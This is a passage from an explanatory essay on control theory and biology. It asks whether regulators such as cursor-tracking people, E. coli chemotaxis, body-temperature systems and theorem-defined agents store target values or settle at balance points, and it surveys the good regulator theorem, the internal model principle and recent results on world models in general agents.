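Putting the second equation into the first gives y = k(r − y) + d. Moving the terms in y to one side gives (1 + k)y = kr + d, so

y = (kr + d)/(1 + k)

A disturbance of d therefore moves the cursor by only d/(1 + k). With k = 50 and r = 20, the cursor settles at 1000/51, or about 19.6 millimetres, without a disturbance. A disturbance of 10 millimetres raises this to 1010/51, or about 19.8 millimetres. The cursor moves by about 0.2 millimetres instead of 10 because the handle's contribution drops from 19.6 to 9.8 millimetres.

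The cursor stops slightly short of 20 because this kind of controller produces output only while there is an error. Kennaway's main example is an *integrating* controller, which keeps changing its output while any error remains and so removes the error completely under constant conditions. Raising the gain also shrinks the error, but delays in real loops limit how far the gain can be raised. With a delay of a tenth of a second, Kennaway's integrating controller becomes unstable at a gain of roughly 10.

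These figures are realistic for people. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised subjects, who kept the cursor within about 2 per cent of the full scale.

However, a passive device can obey the same equation. One example is a bead held between two springs, one of them 50 times as stiff as the other. The far end of the stiff spring is fixed at 20 millimetres. If somebody moves the far end of the weak spring by 10 millimetres, the bead moves by about 0.2 millimetres. Steps 3 and 4 of the test would give the same result for the bead as for the cursor. Steps 5 and 6 distinguish them, because the bead has no energy supply and no sensing to block.

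### Why correlations mislead

If the controlled variable y stays close to its reference value r, the output o must stay close to r − d, so it mirrors the disturbance d. In Powers's experiments, the correlation between handle position and disturbance normally had a magnitude above 0.99, while the correlation between the controlled cursor and either of them was normally below 0.1. Yet the subjects could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor.

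According to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Powers's theory predicts that if a system controls its input, there will be no reliable statistical relationship between input and output. This is too strong as a general statement. In the equations above, with r fixed and no noise, o = k(r − y) makes the correlation between output and controlled variable exactly −1, however little either one varies. A weaker correlation must therefore come from something other than control itself.

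Noise in a person's perception can make their output correlate only weakly with the variable they control. Suppose the person misjudges the cursor's height by random amounts of about 1 millimetre, while the disturbance typically varies by about 10 millimetres. With a gain of 50, the output then has a correlation of about −0.995 with the disturbance but only about −0.1 with the cursor's height. The loop has removed nearly all the cursor movement the disturbance would have caused, and the remaining movement comes mostly from the person's misjudgements.

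Integration weakens the correlation even without noise. Kennaway simulated an integrating controller for 1,000 seconds with a fixed reference. The output's correlation was −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the controlled variable. In this controller, the error sets the output's *rate of change*, and a quantity that wanders within limits has no correlation in the long run with its own rate of change. The reason is that, for any quantity x,

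∫ x (dx/dt) dt = ½(final x² − initial x²)

which is zero if x ends where it began. Powers's data suggested that his subjects also worked roughly by integration.

An observer who looks for whatever correlates with behaviour will therefore discard the controlled variable and keep the disturbance, which then looks like a stimulus that triggers a response. Powers gives the example of a bird with fixed eyes that turns its head to follow a bug. The head turns by almost exactly the angle that the bug moves, as if the bird had a finely calibrated reflex. But if the head follows the bug perfectly, the bug's image stays still on the retina, so the supposed reflex has no change to respond to. The precision comes from geometry, because a one-degree turn of the head shifts the image exactly as far as a one-degree movement of the bug.

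Powers called this the behavioural illusion. The relation between disturbance and output reflects the surroundings and reveals little about the organism, which is why the gain k is missing from o ≈ r − d. He demonstrated it by changing the computer program so that the handle had a stronger effect near the edges of the screen than near the centre. The subjects changed their handle movements to compensate, and most noticed nothing different. Anyone who plotted handle position against disturbance would have found a curved "law of behaviour" that was really a property of the program.

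Kennaway illustrates the same mistake with a heated room. If the furnace runs less whenever a candle burns near the thermostat, an investigator who doesn't know about the thermostat may look for a candle detector in the furnace.

Powers concluded that the basis of experimental psychology breaks down for such systems. His experiments show that the illusion is real, but it arises only when a person's actions affect what she senses. That condition isn't met when someone presses a button after a brief flash, because the press cannot change the flash. Researchers therefore have to examine each experiment to determine how much of psychology his criticism applies to.

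### A robot that shoots at blue things

A guess about the controlled variable can look right for a long time if nobody tries the disturbance that would show it is wrong. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical robot that moves forward, sweeps the area with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say the robot exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

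Suppose an investigator tests this guess by carrying ten blue boxes into the room. Without the robot, the number of blue objects would rise by ten. With the robot there, the number soon falls back to zero. The laser is clearly responsible, and the boxes remain intact when the camera is covered, so the guess passes the test.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. On every visit, the robot fires through the hologram to no effect and leaves the projector alone. In another variation, somebody fits the robot with a lens that reverses the colours, and it begins shooting at yellow objects. It doesn't try to stop the person or remove the lens.

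A better guess is that the robot controls the amount of blue its camera registers. This explains the lens, since yellow objects now register as blue and shooting them removes the signal. The hologram is harder to explain, because the robot cannot reduce the blue it registers there either. Alexander concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor", which carries out its program without minimising anything, and that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to whoever built it.

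In the replies, a reader who favoured Powers's theory objected that the robot does have a goal. In its intended surroundings, firing the laser brings the number of blue objects back to zero, so the robot is a control system and that number is its controlled variable. The hologram is a disturbance it cannot overcome, just as a strong enough heat source can overwhelm a thermostat. He argued that having a program no more rules out having a goal than being made of atoms does.

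Alexander answered that the program is just stimulus and response, because the laser fires when the camera registers blue. His opponent pointed out that a thermostat is also a stimulus-response device when it is taken off the wall and tested on a bench, because feedback exists only when the device can change what it senses. Alexander also argued that a real goal should be stable, so a robot that really wanted to kill terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to make it build cars. He also said that if the robot's goal were to see as little blue as possible, it should shoot its own camera once and stop. Another reader replied that a system can have a goal without pursuing it efficiently.

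Much of this is a disagreement about the word "goal". Alexander demands stability, which is much more than control. A thermostat would fail that test too, because it doesn't stop anyone from turning its dial. The robot does control the amount of blue in its view, but only where its laser works. Alexander is still right about what matters most for prediction. Someone who took "minimise blue" literally would expect the robot to shoot the projector once it knew how projectors work, but it never does.

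### How the value is set

Kennaway notes that an investigator who has correctly guessed the controlled variable must still find what the system senses, which may be closely related to the measured variable but not identical to it. The investigator must also find the system's output, its reference, and the mechanism that produces the output from the sensed quantity and the reference. For example, it is easy to show that mammals control their deep body temperature, but harder to find out how they sense it.

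The reference is particularly hard to observe. Powers writes that in living things, processes inside the organism set it, and observers see it only indirectly, as the state in which the organism prefers to keep its input. He regarded it as another name for purpose. In one experiment he asked people to hold the cursor at "some other position" than the centre, and they held it there just as steadily. The apparatus had not changed, so something about the person must have set the new position.

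That is good evidence that the value depends on the person, but it doesn't show what form the value takes inside her. Like the formula for Watt's governor, the handle's equation simplifies to one with no target, o = 1000 − 50y. A nervous system could produce this output by subtracting the sensed height from a signal for the desired height, or by combining a steady push of 1,000 units with an opposing push that grows with the cursor's height. Both would pass Powers's test with the same scores.

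## Targets that are reached without being stored

The person holding the cursor at height y may be using either a *comparison loop* with a stored target of 20 millimetres, o = k(20 − y), or a *steady-push loop*, o = 1000 − ky. At a gain of k = 50 these are the same equation, so both loops settle at about 19.6 millimetres and an observer cannot distinguish them by disturbing the cursor.

Changing the gain can distinguish the two loops. If k doubles to 100, the comparison loop settles at 2000/101, or about 19.8 millimetres, slightly nearer to 20 than before. The steady-push loop drops to 1000/101, or about 9.9 millimetres. It had settled near 20 only because its push happened to suit its gain, so anything that alters the gain, such as fatigue or a drug, moves the cursor.

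### Whether the constant is a target in disguise

One objection is that the 1,000 is the stored target in different units. Suppose the eye's signal is 50 units per millimetre. The signal is then 1,000 when the cursor is at 20 millimetres, and the loop subtracts it from a stored 1,000. On this reading, doubling k is better described as miscalibrating the sensor than as strengthening the correction. A thermostat whose thermometer read double would also settle at about half the intended temperature, but its dial would still store the target.

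The objection is right about some mechanisms that fit the equation. The steam-engine governor with the adjustable spring is roughly one of them, with the spring's tension as the constant. But the equation also fits an arm muscle whose constant is just the 1,000 units of force it pulls with whenever nothing inhibits it. Raising that constant to 1,200 would move the cursor to about 23.5 millimetres, yet nothing in the loop uses the constant as information about a desired height.

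So whether the 1,000 is a stored target depends on the mechanism, not the equation. Even if it is stored, it specifies 20 millimetres only together with k.

### Two drives that cancel

A system can also settle at a value that appears nowhere in it, in any units. Suppose one process cools a body at temperature T with strength 2(T − 10), and another warms it with strength 3(30 − T). At 25 degrees the cooling strength is 30 and the warming strength is 15, so the body cools. At 20 degrees they are 20 and 30, so it warms. At 22 degrees both are 24, so the temperature stays constant.

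The 22 is a balance point. Subtracting the cooling drive from the warming drive gives

3(30 − T) − 2(T − 10) = 110 − 5T = 5(22 − T)

An investigator who could measure only the net effect would describe the system as a controller with a target of 22 and a gain of 5. If the cooling gain then rises from 2 to 3, the drives cancel at 20, and the net effect becomes 6(20 − T). The apparent target and the apparent gain change together because both depend on the gains of the two drives.

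For a cooling gain a and a warming gain b, the balance point is (10a + 30b)/(a + b), a weighted average of 10 and 30. Those two temperatures might reasonably count as stored targets, one for each drive. But the body never settles at either while both drives work, and if the cooling failed, the body would warm to 30.

Engineers can deliberately build a system that reaches a target without storing it. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* describes an electronic circuit in which artificial neurons send pulses that depend on temperature, and the pulses control a single device that changes the temperature. The circuit holds the temperature at a steady value, which is a property of the whole system and which its designers do not know in advance.

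### How a bacterium returns to its baseline

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, which it interrupts with tumbles that point it in a new direction. Receptors in its membrane control an enzyme called CheA, and the more active CheA is, the more often the cell tumbles. An attractant such as the amino acid serine lowers CheA's activity, so a cell swimming toward more serine swims straight for longer. If the serine then stays at the higher level, CheA's activity returns to its baseline, and the cell can respond to the next change.

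The return depends on small chemical tags, called methyl groups, that make the receptors more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds them and another, CheB, removes them. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism by which such a network adapts without needing finely tuned parameters. In a simplified version, CheR adds tags at a steady rate R, while CheB works only on active receptors and removes tags at a rate bA, where A is the activity. The number of tags m then changes according to

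dm/dt = R − bA = b(R/b − A)

The number of tags stops changing only when the activity A equals R/b. This value doesn't depend on the concentration of attractant, so the activity returns to the same baseline at any concentration. With R = 2 and b = 4, the baseline is 0.5. If a burst of serine pushes the activity down to 0.2, CheR adds 2 tags per unit of time while CheB removes only 0.8, so tags accumulate until the activity is back at 0.5.

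In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues identified this as integral feedback, the principle behind Kennaway's integrating controller. Here the number of tags is the running total of how far the activity has been from its baseline.

Written as b(R/b − A), the equation seems to compare the activity with a stored R/b. Written as R − bA, it has the form of the steady-push loop, and doubling b halves the baseline just as doubling k halved the cursor's height. The second form is closer to the chemistry, in which two enzymes work against each other and no molecule holds their ratio. (Control theorists do treat an integrator as a simple internal model, but what it models is a constant disturbance.)

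### Gathering at a preferred acidity or temperature

Bacteria also gather where conditions are neither too acidic nor too alkaline, or neither too hot nor too cold. *E. coli* has two main types of receptor, Tar and Tsr. Tar makes the cell swim toward acid, and Tsr makes it swim away. Yang and Sourjik (2012), in *Opposite responses by different chemoreceptors set a tunable preference point*, attributed the cell's preferred acidity to this opposition. Hu and Tu (2013), in *Precision Sensing by Two Opposing Gradient Sensors*, modelled how cells can find that acidity from either more acidic or more alkaline surroundings.

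*Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors* reports that cells without the Tar receptor swam away from acid, while cells without Tsr swam toward it, even at around pH 5 (neutral is pH 7). Cells with neither receptor did not respond. Cells with only one of the receptors have nothing to stop them at the preferred acidity, so that preference exists only when both receptors are working. The repulsion through Tsr was much stronger around pH 5 than between pH 6 and 7, which helps explain why cells with both receptors turn back before they reach strong acid.

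Temperature is more complicated because Tar and Tsr respond to it alike. In *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli*, Paulick, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2017) attached fluorescent labels to two proteins in the signalling pathway so that their light tracked CheA's activity. They raised the temperature in 3-degree steps between 21 and 42 degrees.

Cells in a plain salt solution always responded as if warmth were an attractant. The response weakened above 30 degrees but never reversed, so these cells had no preferred temperature. High levels of serine and an aspartate-like attractant together made the cells seek cold at every temperature. Cells adapted to only one of the two attractants sought warmth at low temperatures and cold at high ones. In a channel that ran from 23.5 to 41.5 degrees, cells adapted to serine gathered at an intermediate point.

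The methyl tags explain the difference. A receptor with few tags makes the cell seek warmth, and one with many tags makes it seek cold. Serine binds to Tsr, which gains tags as it adapts, while Tar keeps few. The two receptors then steer the cell in opposite directions, as they do for acidity. Paulick and colleagues engineered cells with only one type of receptor, and in these cells the response did not reverse at any temperature, whatever the concentration of attractant.

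Opposition between the two receptor types is not enough to produce a preferred temperature. As the cell's overall response to warming shrinks toward zero, the change in tags that follows it shrinks too, so with perfect adaptation the response could approach zero but never cross it. In the researchers' model, a receptor whose tagging sites are nearly full adapts poorly. Its changes no longer offset those of the other type, and the response can change sign. The preferred temperature therefore depends on a partial failure of the integral feedback.

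It also depends on the proportions of the two receptors, which vary as a culture grows. Cells in serine reversed their response at a lower temperature if they came from a sparse culture, and did not reverse it at all if they came from a dense one. The temperature may nonetheless be useful to them. Serine promoted growth at 24 degrees but hindered it at 39, and the delay it caused was shortest at 30. If natural selection favoured gathering there, the preferred temperature has a biological function, although nothing in the cell specifies it. (Aspartate affected growth much less, so this explanation covers serine better.)

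### The dispute over body temperature

*Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* gives the standard account of how the body regulates its temperature, in which a mechanism in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, acts as a thermostat, coordinating heat production and heat loss through a set point for core temperature.

Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, rejects this account. He argues that shivering, burning fat for heat, widening the blood vessels in the skin and moving somewhere cooler belong to separate loops. Each loop has its own sensors and nerve pathways and starts at its own combination of skin and core temperatures. The loops work together because they act on the same body. When shivering warms the core, for example, core temperature rises above the threshold for burning fat, so fat burning stops too. No part of the brain needs to calculate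 an overall temperature or compare it with 37 degrees.

Part of this dispute is about words. Physiologists use "set point" for a reference signal in a central controller, for the threshold of a single loop, and for the level at which body temperature settles. Romanovsky accepts that the thresholds and the settled level exist, but proposes calling the level a "balance point" because "set point" makes people look for a reference signal. He also makes the factual claim that the system as a whole has no stored target.

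Romanovsky's evidence includes cases in which thresholds move separately. In endotoxin shock, a severe reaction to bacterial toxins, the brain temperature at which an animal starts producing extra heat falls by 2 degrees, while the temperature at which it widens the blood vessels in its tail falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. Lowering a single stored target should have moved both. Critics reply that an animal in shock needs narrow vessels to keep up its blood pressure, so the vessels are not free to regulate temperature. Romanovsky answers that it only matters whether the thresholds can move independently, not why. This answer seems inadequate, because a central target with an override for blood pressure would produce the same pattern. Separate shifts would be more convincing in conditions where no other system needs the vessels.

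Fever is good evidence that something can shift several temperature-control loops together. A stored temperature would do this, but so would a chemical signal that reached each loop. Someone whose temperature is rising toward 39 degrees may shiver and pull up the blankets at 38, as would be expected if the body had a thermostat and infection raised its setting. The two-drive example can behave in the same way. If the 10 and the 30 both rise by 2 degrees, the drives cancel at 24 instead of 22, and the net gain is still 5. Goldstein (2024), in *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory*, similarly explains fever as a shift in the input–output curves of the nerves that control sweating and blood flow to the skin. He still describes comparators with set points, which he calls "homeostats", but he regards them as metaphors.

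Some findings in rodents also suggest that fever is more than ordinary cold defence with a higher target. According to Romanovsky, two brain areas seem to help produce heat in response to bacterial toxins, or to a chemical messenger involved in fever, but not in response to cold. Raising the target alone would not bring additional brain areas into use.

Recordings and stimulation of neurons in the hypothalamus have produced some evidence for each side. *Central neural pathways for thermoregulation* (Morrison and Nakamura, 2011) describes central circuits that hold body temperature steady in heat and cold and alter it during inflammation. Many neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus fire faster as the brain warms. Experiments by Kanosue and colleagues, which Romanovsky reviews, showed that a rise in these neurons' activity triggers defences against heat and a fall triggers defences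 against cold. The pathways for shivering, fat-burning and blood flow to the skin all receive input from these warm-sensitive cells, which looks like central control.

Almeida and colleagues found that rats can still seek warmth or cold without an intact preoptic area, although the automatic responses need it. Neurons that fire faster in a warmer brain may only be a shared thermometer, with each pathway responding to them at its own threshold. To show that the brain stores a target temperature, researchers would have to find a state that does not simply follow brain temperature and whose changes shift the thresholds together.

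The recent review *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* follows Romanovsky in treating each threshold as a set point for one response, with the overall balance emerging from all of them. Wilkinson's *What is Balance?* (2025) suggests a way to describe this. A viable body temperature is a goal in the sense of a condition in the world, and many set points in the body serve as proxies for it, none of which has to represent 37 degrees.

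### Calcium and glucose across a population

Hormones keep blood calcium and glucose fairly steady, and textbooks commonly say that both have set points. Fitzgerald and Bean (2018), in *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, looked for evidence of set points in the differences between people. Parathyroid hormone raises calcium. If people had different stored targets for calcium and reached them by adjusting this hormone, those with higher targets would need more of it, so calcium and the hormone should rise together across a population. Insulin lowers glucose, so people with lower glucose targets should have more insulin.

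They illustrate the reasoning with two towns. In one town, every house has a thermostat, and residents choose their settings without regard to insulation. Warmer houses use more energy on average. In the other, every house has a radiator with four elements and no thermostat. The elements come on when the temperature falls below 22, 20, 18 and 16 degrees respectively. Draughty houses are colder and have more elements running, so colder houses use more energy.

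The published data resembled the town with the radiators. Fitzgerald and Bean found ten correlations, and all ten had the opposite sign to the one they expected set points to produce. In one study, calcium correlated with parathyroid hormone at −0.195 among 486 women and −0.120 among 460 men. Glucose and insulin correlated at about 0.4 among more than 7,000 healthy children. The rest of the evidence is less solid. Two of the ten correlations were not statistically significant, and two others have printed P values far too small for their sample sizes. One of these is a correlation of only 0.0249 among 3,247 people.

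The inference also assumes that a healthy person's level reflects her set point, which holds only if control is nearly perfect. Suppose two houses have identical thermostats that follow o = 50(20 − y), where o is the heat supplied and y is the indoor temperature, and it is 0 degrees outside. Each unit of heat warms the well-sealed house by 1 degree and the draughty house by half a degree. The well-sealed house settles at 19.6 degrees and uses 19.6 units, while the draughty house settles at 19.2 degrees and uses 38.5. The colder house uses more energy, as in the town with the radiators, although both houses store a target of 20 degrees.

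The correlations therefore count against one kind of set-point theory, in which people have different targets and their bodies reach them almost exactly. They cannot rule out a version in which people have similar targets and their bodies miss them by small amounts. Fitzgerald and Bean also accept that a balance of processes is compatible with a correlation in either direction, so this test could not have counted against their own explanation.

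### What moves the settled value

An intervention can reveal more than a comparison between people, provided that the investigator measures both where the variable settles and how far a disturbance then moves it. In the three numerical examples, a disturbance of 10 units gives these results:

| System | Internal change | Settled value | Movement under the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison loop, o = 50(20 − y) | None | 19.6 | 0.20 |
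| | Gain from 50 to 100 | 19.8 | 0.10 |
| | Stored target from 20 to 24 | 23.5 | 0.20 |
| Steady-push loop, o = 1000 − 50y | None | 19.6 | 0.20 |
| | Gain from 50 to 100 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| | Constant from 1,000 to 1,200 | 23.5 | 0.20 |
| Opposed drives, 2(T − 10) and 3(30 − T) | None | 22 | 2.0 |
| | Cooling gain from 2 to 3 | 20 | 1.7 |
| | Warming drive's 30 raised to 35 | 25 | 2.0 |

Changing the stored target in the comparison loop moves the settled value without changing the resistance to disturbances. Changing a gain in the steady-push loop or the opposed drives changes both, which is the most useful sign of a balance point. But changing the constant push or the warming drive's 30 also moves only the settled value, so a parameter that does this is not necessarily a stored target. The comparison loop differs from the other two because its settled value hardly moves when its gain changes.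 This holds only for gain applied after the comparison, since a badly calibrated sensor shifts the settled value of any thermostat.

Experiments on *E. coli* have come close to this test. Alon, Surette and colleagues varied the concentrations of the proteins in its signalling network. This greatly changed the cells' steady-state behaviour and the time they took to adapt, but the cells still returned precisely to their new baseline. This fits a baseline that comes from the working rates of the enzymes, which also govern how fast the cell recovers.

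Failing to find a state that changes only the value a system settles at is weaker evidence against a stored target than finding one is evidence for it. Someone testing a heating system could install a bigger boiler, insulate the walls and recalibrate the sensor, yet miss the stored target because they never turned the thermostat dial.

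## What control theory proves about the inside of a regulator

Four results, one from 1970, one from the mid-1970s and two from 2025, each show something about how a regulator relates to its environment. None shows that the regulator represents its target, although all four resemble a theorem that would. If a theorem did show that every successful regulator must contain a stored target, investigators would not have to search for one.

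### The simplest optimal regulator

The oldest result comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a system with several possible states, a regulator with several possible actions, and an outcome that depends on both. They measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy.

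Suppose an unheated house is at 8 degrees on cold days and 14 on mild days. Low heat adds 6 degrees and high heat adds 12. A regulator that uses high heat on cold days and low heat on mild days keeps the house at 20 every day, so the entropy of the temperature is zero.

The proof depends on one step, which shows that in any given state of the system, everything an optimal regulator does leads to the same outcome. Suppose that on cold days an optimal regulator's actions sometimes lead to one temperature and sometimes to another. It could lower the entropy by shifting its choices toward whichever temperature is more common overall, so it was not optimal.

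The regulator may still have several equivalent actions. If the house also has electric heaters as powerful as the boiler on high, the regulator could toss a coin between them on cold days and do no worse. Conant and Ashby regard such a regulator as unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its action r is a function of the system's state s:

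r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby call this function a model. They concluded that a good regulator must build a model, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong post, reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations but that people dispute whether it proves what its title claims. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) observes that the 1970 result covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and credits blog posts by John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with noticing that the paper proves less than its title claims. Wentworth's post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. A device that just output a weather reading it was given could therefore count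 as a model of the weather.

The theorem has even less to offer on targets. In the example, low heat on cold days and no heat on mild days would keep the house at 14 degrees, and the entropy would again be zero. Conant and Ashby begin by describing regulation as keeping events within a "good" set, but their measure of success ignores which events are good. (Their proof assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same spread of outcomes, and they treat other cases as a harmless complication.)

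### When memory has to contain a model

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator really must contain a model. In a simple example, a taxi driver studies a traffic map at breakfast and cannot look at it again. She wants to remember as little as possible, but when a passenger later names a destination, she has to take the best route.

The driver can safely confuse two traffic patterns only if the best route to each destination a passenger might name is the same under both. If the destinations are varied enough, no two different patterns meet this condition, so her memory must preserve everything she learned about the traffic from the map. Wentworth proves a general version in which the memory is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states, given the earlier information.

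This is a much more substantial model than the function h. It also requires stronger assumptions, namely that the regulator decides optimally, that it receives information in at least two stages, that storing information uses resources, and that the later information can change what counts as success. The passenger's destination serves as the goal here, and the driver receives it from outside after she has formed her model.

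### Perfect regulation and the integrator

Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance. For example, when icy air blows past a cow, its skin senses the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. They considered it primitive to wait for an error and then correct it. But the internal model principle provides a good reason to use errors.

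Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear controller must meet two conditions if it is to regulate perfectly and keep doing so after small changes in the system's parameters. It must use feedback from the regulated variable, and it must contain, inside the feedback loop, an internal model, which is a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and reference signals. Wonham (2018) divided the principle into two assertions. The first is that perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model. The second is that perfect regulation that survives changes in the parameters requires both error feedback and an internal model.

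A heated room shows how this works. Suppose each unit of heater output o warms the room by g degrees, and the weather contributes d degrees, so the room's temperature is

y = g·o + d

If the target is 20, the weather contributes 10 and g is 1, the heater's output must be 10. It must stay at 10 even though the error is zero, which rules out the controller o = 50(20 − y).

Adding a constant to the output solves the problem for one particular heater. With o = 10 + 50(20 − y), the room settles at exactly 20. But if the heater loses a fifth of its strength (g = 0.8), the room settles at about 19.95. A controller that measured the weather, as the cow's skin does, would also miss the target, because it needs the correct value of g to convert the measurement into heat.

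An integrating controller avoids this problem:

do/dt = K(20 − y)

The output stops changing only when y is exactly 20. It ends at 10 with the original heater and at 12.5 with the weak heater. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) points out that integral control needs no calibration.

When the error is zero, this equation becomes do/dt = 0. A constant disturbance obeys the same equation because its rate of change is also zero. The integrator can therefore generate a constant of any size by itself, and this ability is its internal model of constant disturbances.

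Other kinds of disturbance require different models. If the weather cools steadily, a controller with one integrator leaves the room slightly too cold, and it needs a second integrator to remove the error. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls once a day, the controller needs a component that can oscillate once a day. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, helps to explain why. While the error is zero, the controller receives no error signal, so it has to generate the changing output by itself.

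The principle applies only to perfect regulation. The controller with the constant push had no internal model of the disturbance, yet it missed its target by only 0.05 degrees. Animals also regulate imperfectly. Where the principle does apply, the model can be as simple as the integral feedback that a bacterium carries out through chemical tags.

### A model of a moving target

Francis and Wonham's internal model covers reference signals as well as disturbances. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves, using reference signals alone, that the model is necessary, so a controller may need one even if nothing disturbs it. For example, a telescope that follows a star perfectly must contain a model of the dynamics of the star's apparent motion. This might seem to prove that the controller represents its goal.

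But those dynamics describe how the target moves without specifying where it is. Two stars that move in the same way in different parts of the sky have the same dynamics. For a constant target, the model is do/dt = 0 whether the target is 20 degrees or 25.

An observer cannot read the target from the integrator's value either. In the room with the original heater, an output of 10 holds the temperature at 20 if the weather contributes 10 degrees, and at 25 if it contributes 15. The target of 20 comes from the error signal 20 − y, which the theorem assumes.

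More abstract versions of the principle also make the target part of the problem before there is a controller to solve it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a regulation problem by an environment, the thing to be controlled, and a set of target states.

### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers every good regulator by redefining what it means to have a model. Their systems are deterministic and change in discrete steps. A thermostat illustrates the definitions. Each minute, the room warms by 1 degree if the boiler is on and cools by 1 degree if it is off. A sensor then reports whether the room is at 19 degrees or below, at 21 or above, or in between. The thermostat switches the boiler on at 19 and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

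The *good set* G contains the combinations of regulator state and environment state that an observer accepts. For example, she might accept any temperature from 18 to 22, whether the boiler is on or off.

A *regulating set* R is a non-empty collection of combinations, all inside the good set, that the system never leaves once it has entered. Here one such set is

R = {on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20}

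since the thermostat cycles through these four combinations in order.

The *belief map* ψ maps each regulator state to the set of environment states paired with it in R, so ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}. When the boiler is on, an observer can describe the thermostat as "believing" that the room is at 19 or 20.

The *normative map* φ does the same for G: it gives the environment states that would satisfy the regulator's supposed goal. Here that range is 18 to 22 for both boiler states.

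The word "belief" is appropriate only if the beliefs change sensibly. Suppose someone knows that the boiler is on and the room is at 19 or 20. She can work out that it will be at 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then reports "21 or above", she will conclude that the room is at 21. The thermostat switches the boiler off, and ψ(off) includes 21. Virgo and colleagues allow the thermostat's new belief to be vaguer than hers, but it must include every temperature she still considers possible.

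Their theorem is that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update in this way and always satisfy its assigned norms, with at least one non-empty belief. The proof matches the parts of the two definitions:

1. The system never leaves R exactly when the beliefs update consistently. Both mean that every combination in R leads to another combination in R. The belief map only sorts those combinations by regulator state.
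2. R is non-empty exactly when ψ(x) is non-empty for some regulator state x.
3. R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x. In the example, 19, 20 and 21 all lie between 18 and 22.

A doorstop also satisfies the theorem. It has only one state, so its belief map assigns it a single belief, that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in the regulating set. The belief never changes, because anything that starts in the regulating set stays there. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and do not recommend taking it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue and whose next action depends on what she has learned.

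The doorstop qualifies because the definition of regulation requires only that the system remain in acceptable states from some starting point. The system does not have to oppose a disturbance or use any energy. A ball lying at the bottom of a bowl also qualifies, although it fails Powers's test for control.

### What a general agent's choices reveal

The fourth result, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents that can pursue many goals, such as a robot that follows instructions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has several meanings. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

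The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe its state fully, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent must have at least two actions available and be able to get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and chooses each action based on that goal and what has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a goal might be to repair a machine step by step, or else to find an engineer and alert her. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

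The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, for instance, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

Richens and colleagues show how to extract the probabilities from such an agent's choices without looking inside it. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. An investigator gives the robot an either-or goal: in 100 pushes, the door must open at most r times or more than r times. The investigator designs the goal so that the robot's actions show which option it is pursuing.

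If r is 50, a competent robot should go for "more than 50", and if r is 90, it should go for "at most 90". An optimal robot switches between the options when r reaches 70, so the investigator can infer that the probability is about 0.7. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7 and goals of depth 100, the error is at most about 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.09 for one with δ = 0.5. Deeper goals reduce it further.

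The result does not extend to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. An agent that wants to open a door with one action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of such an agent, however well it performs. The theorem also does not cover a thermostat, because a thermostat cannot take on a sequence of sub-goals.

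The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything or that act partly at random.

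This is a stronger result than Conant and Ashby's. Richens and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's definition of a model because even a regulator that did the same thing in every state could meet it. But they say that the information exists in the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, and that this does not prove the agent uses it to plan.

### Why the target is missing

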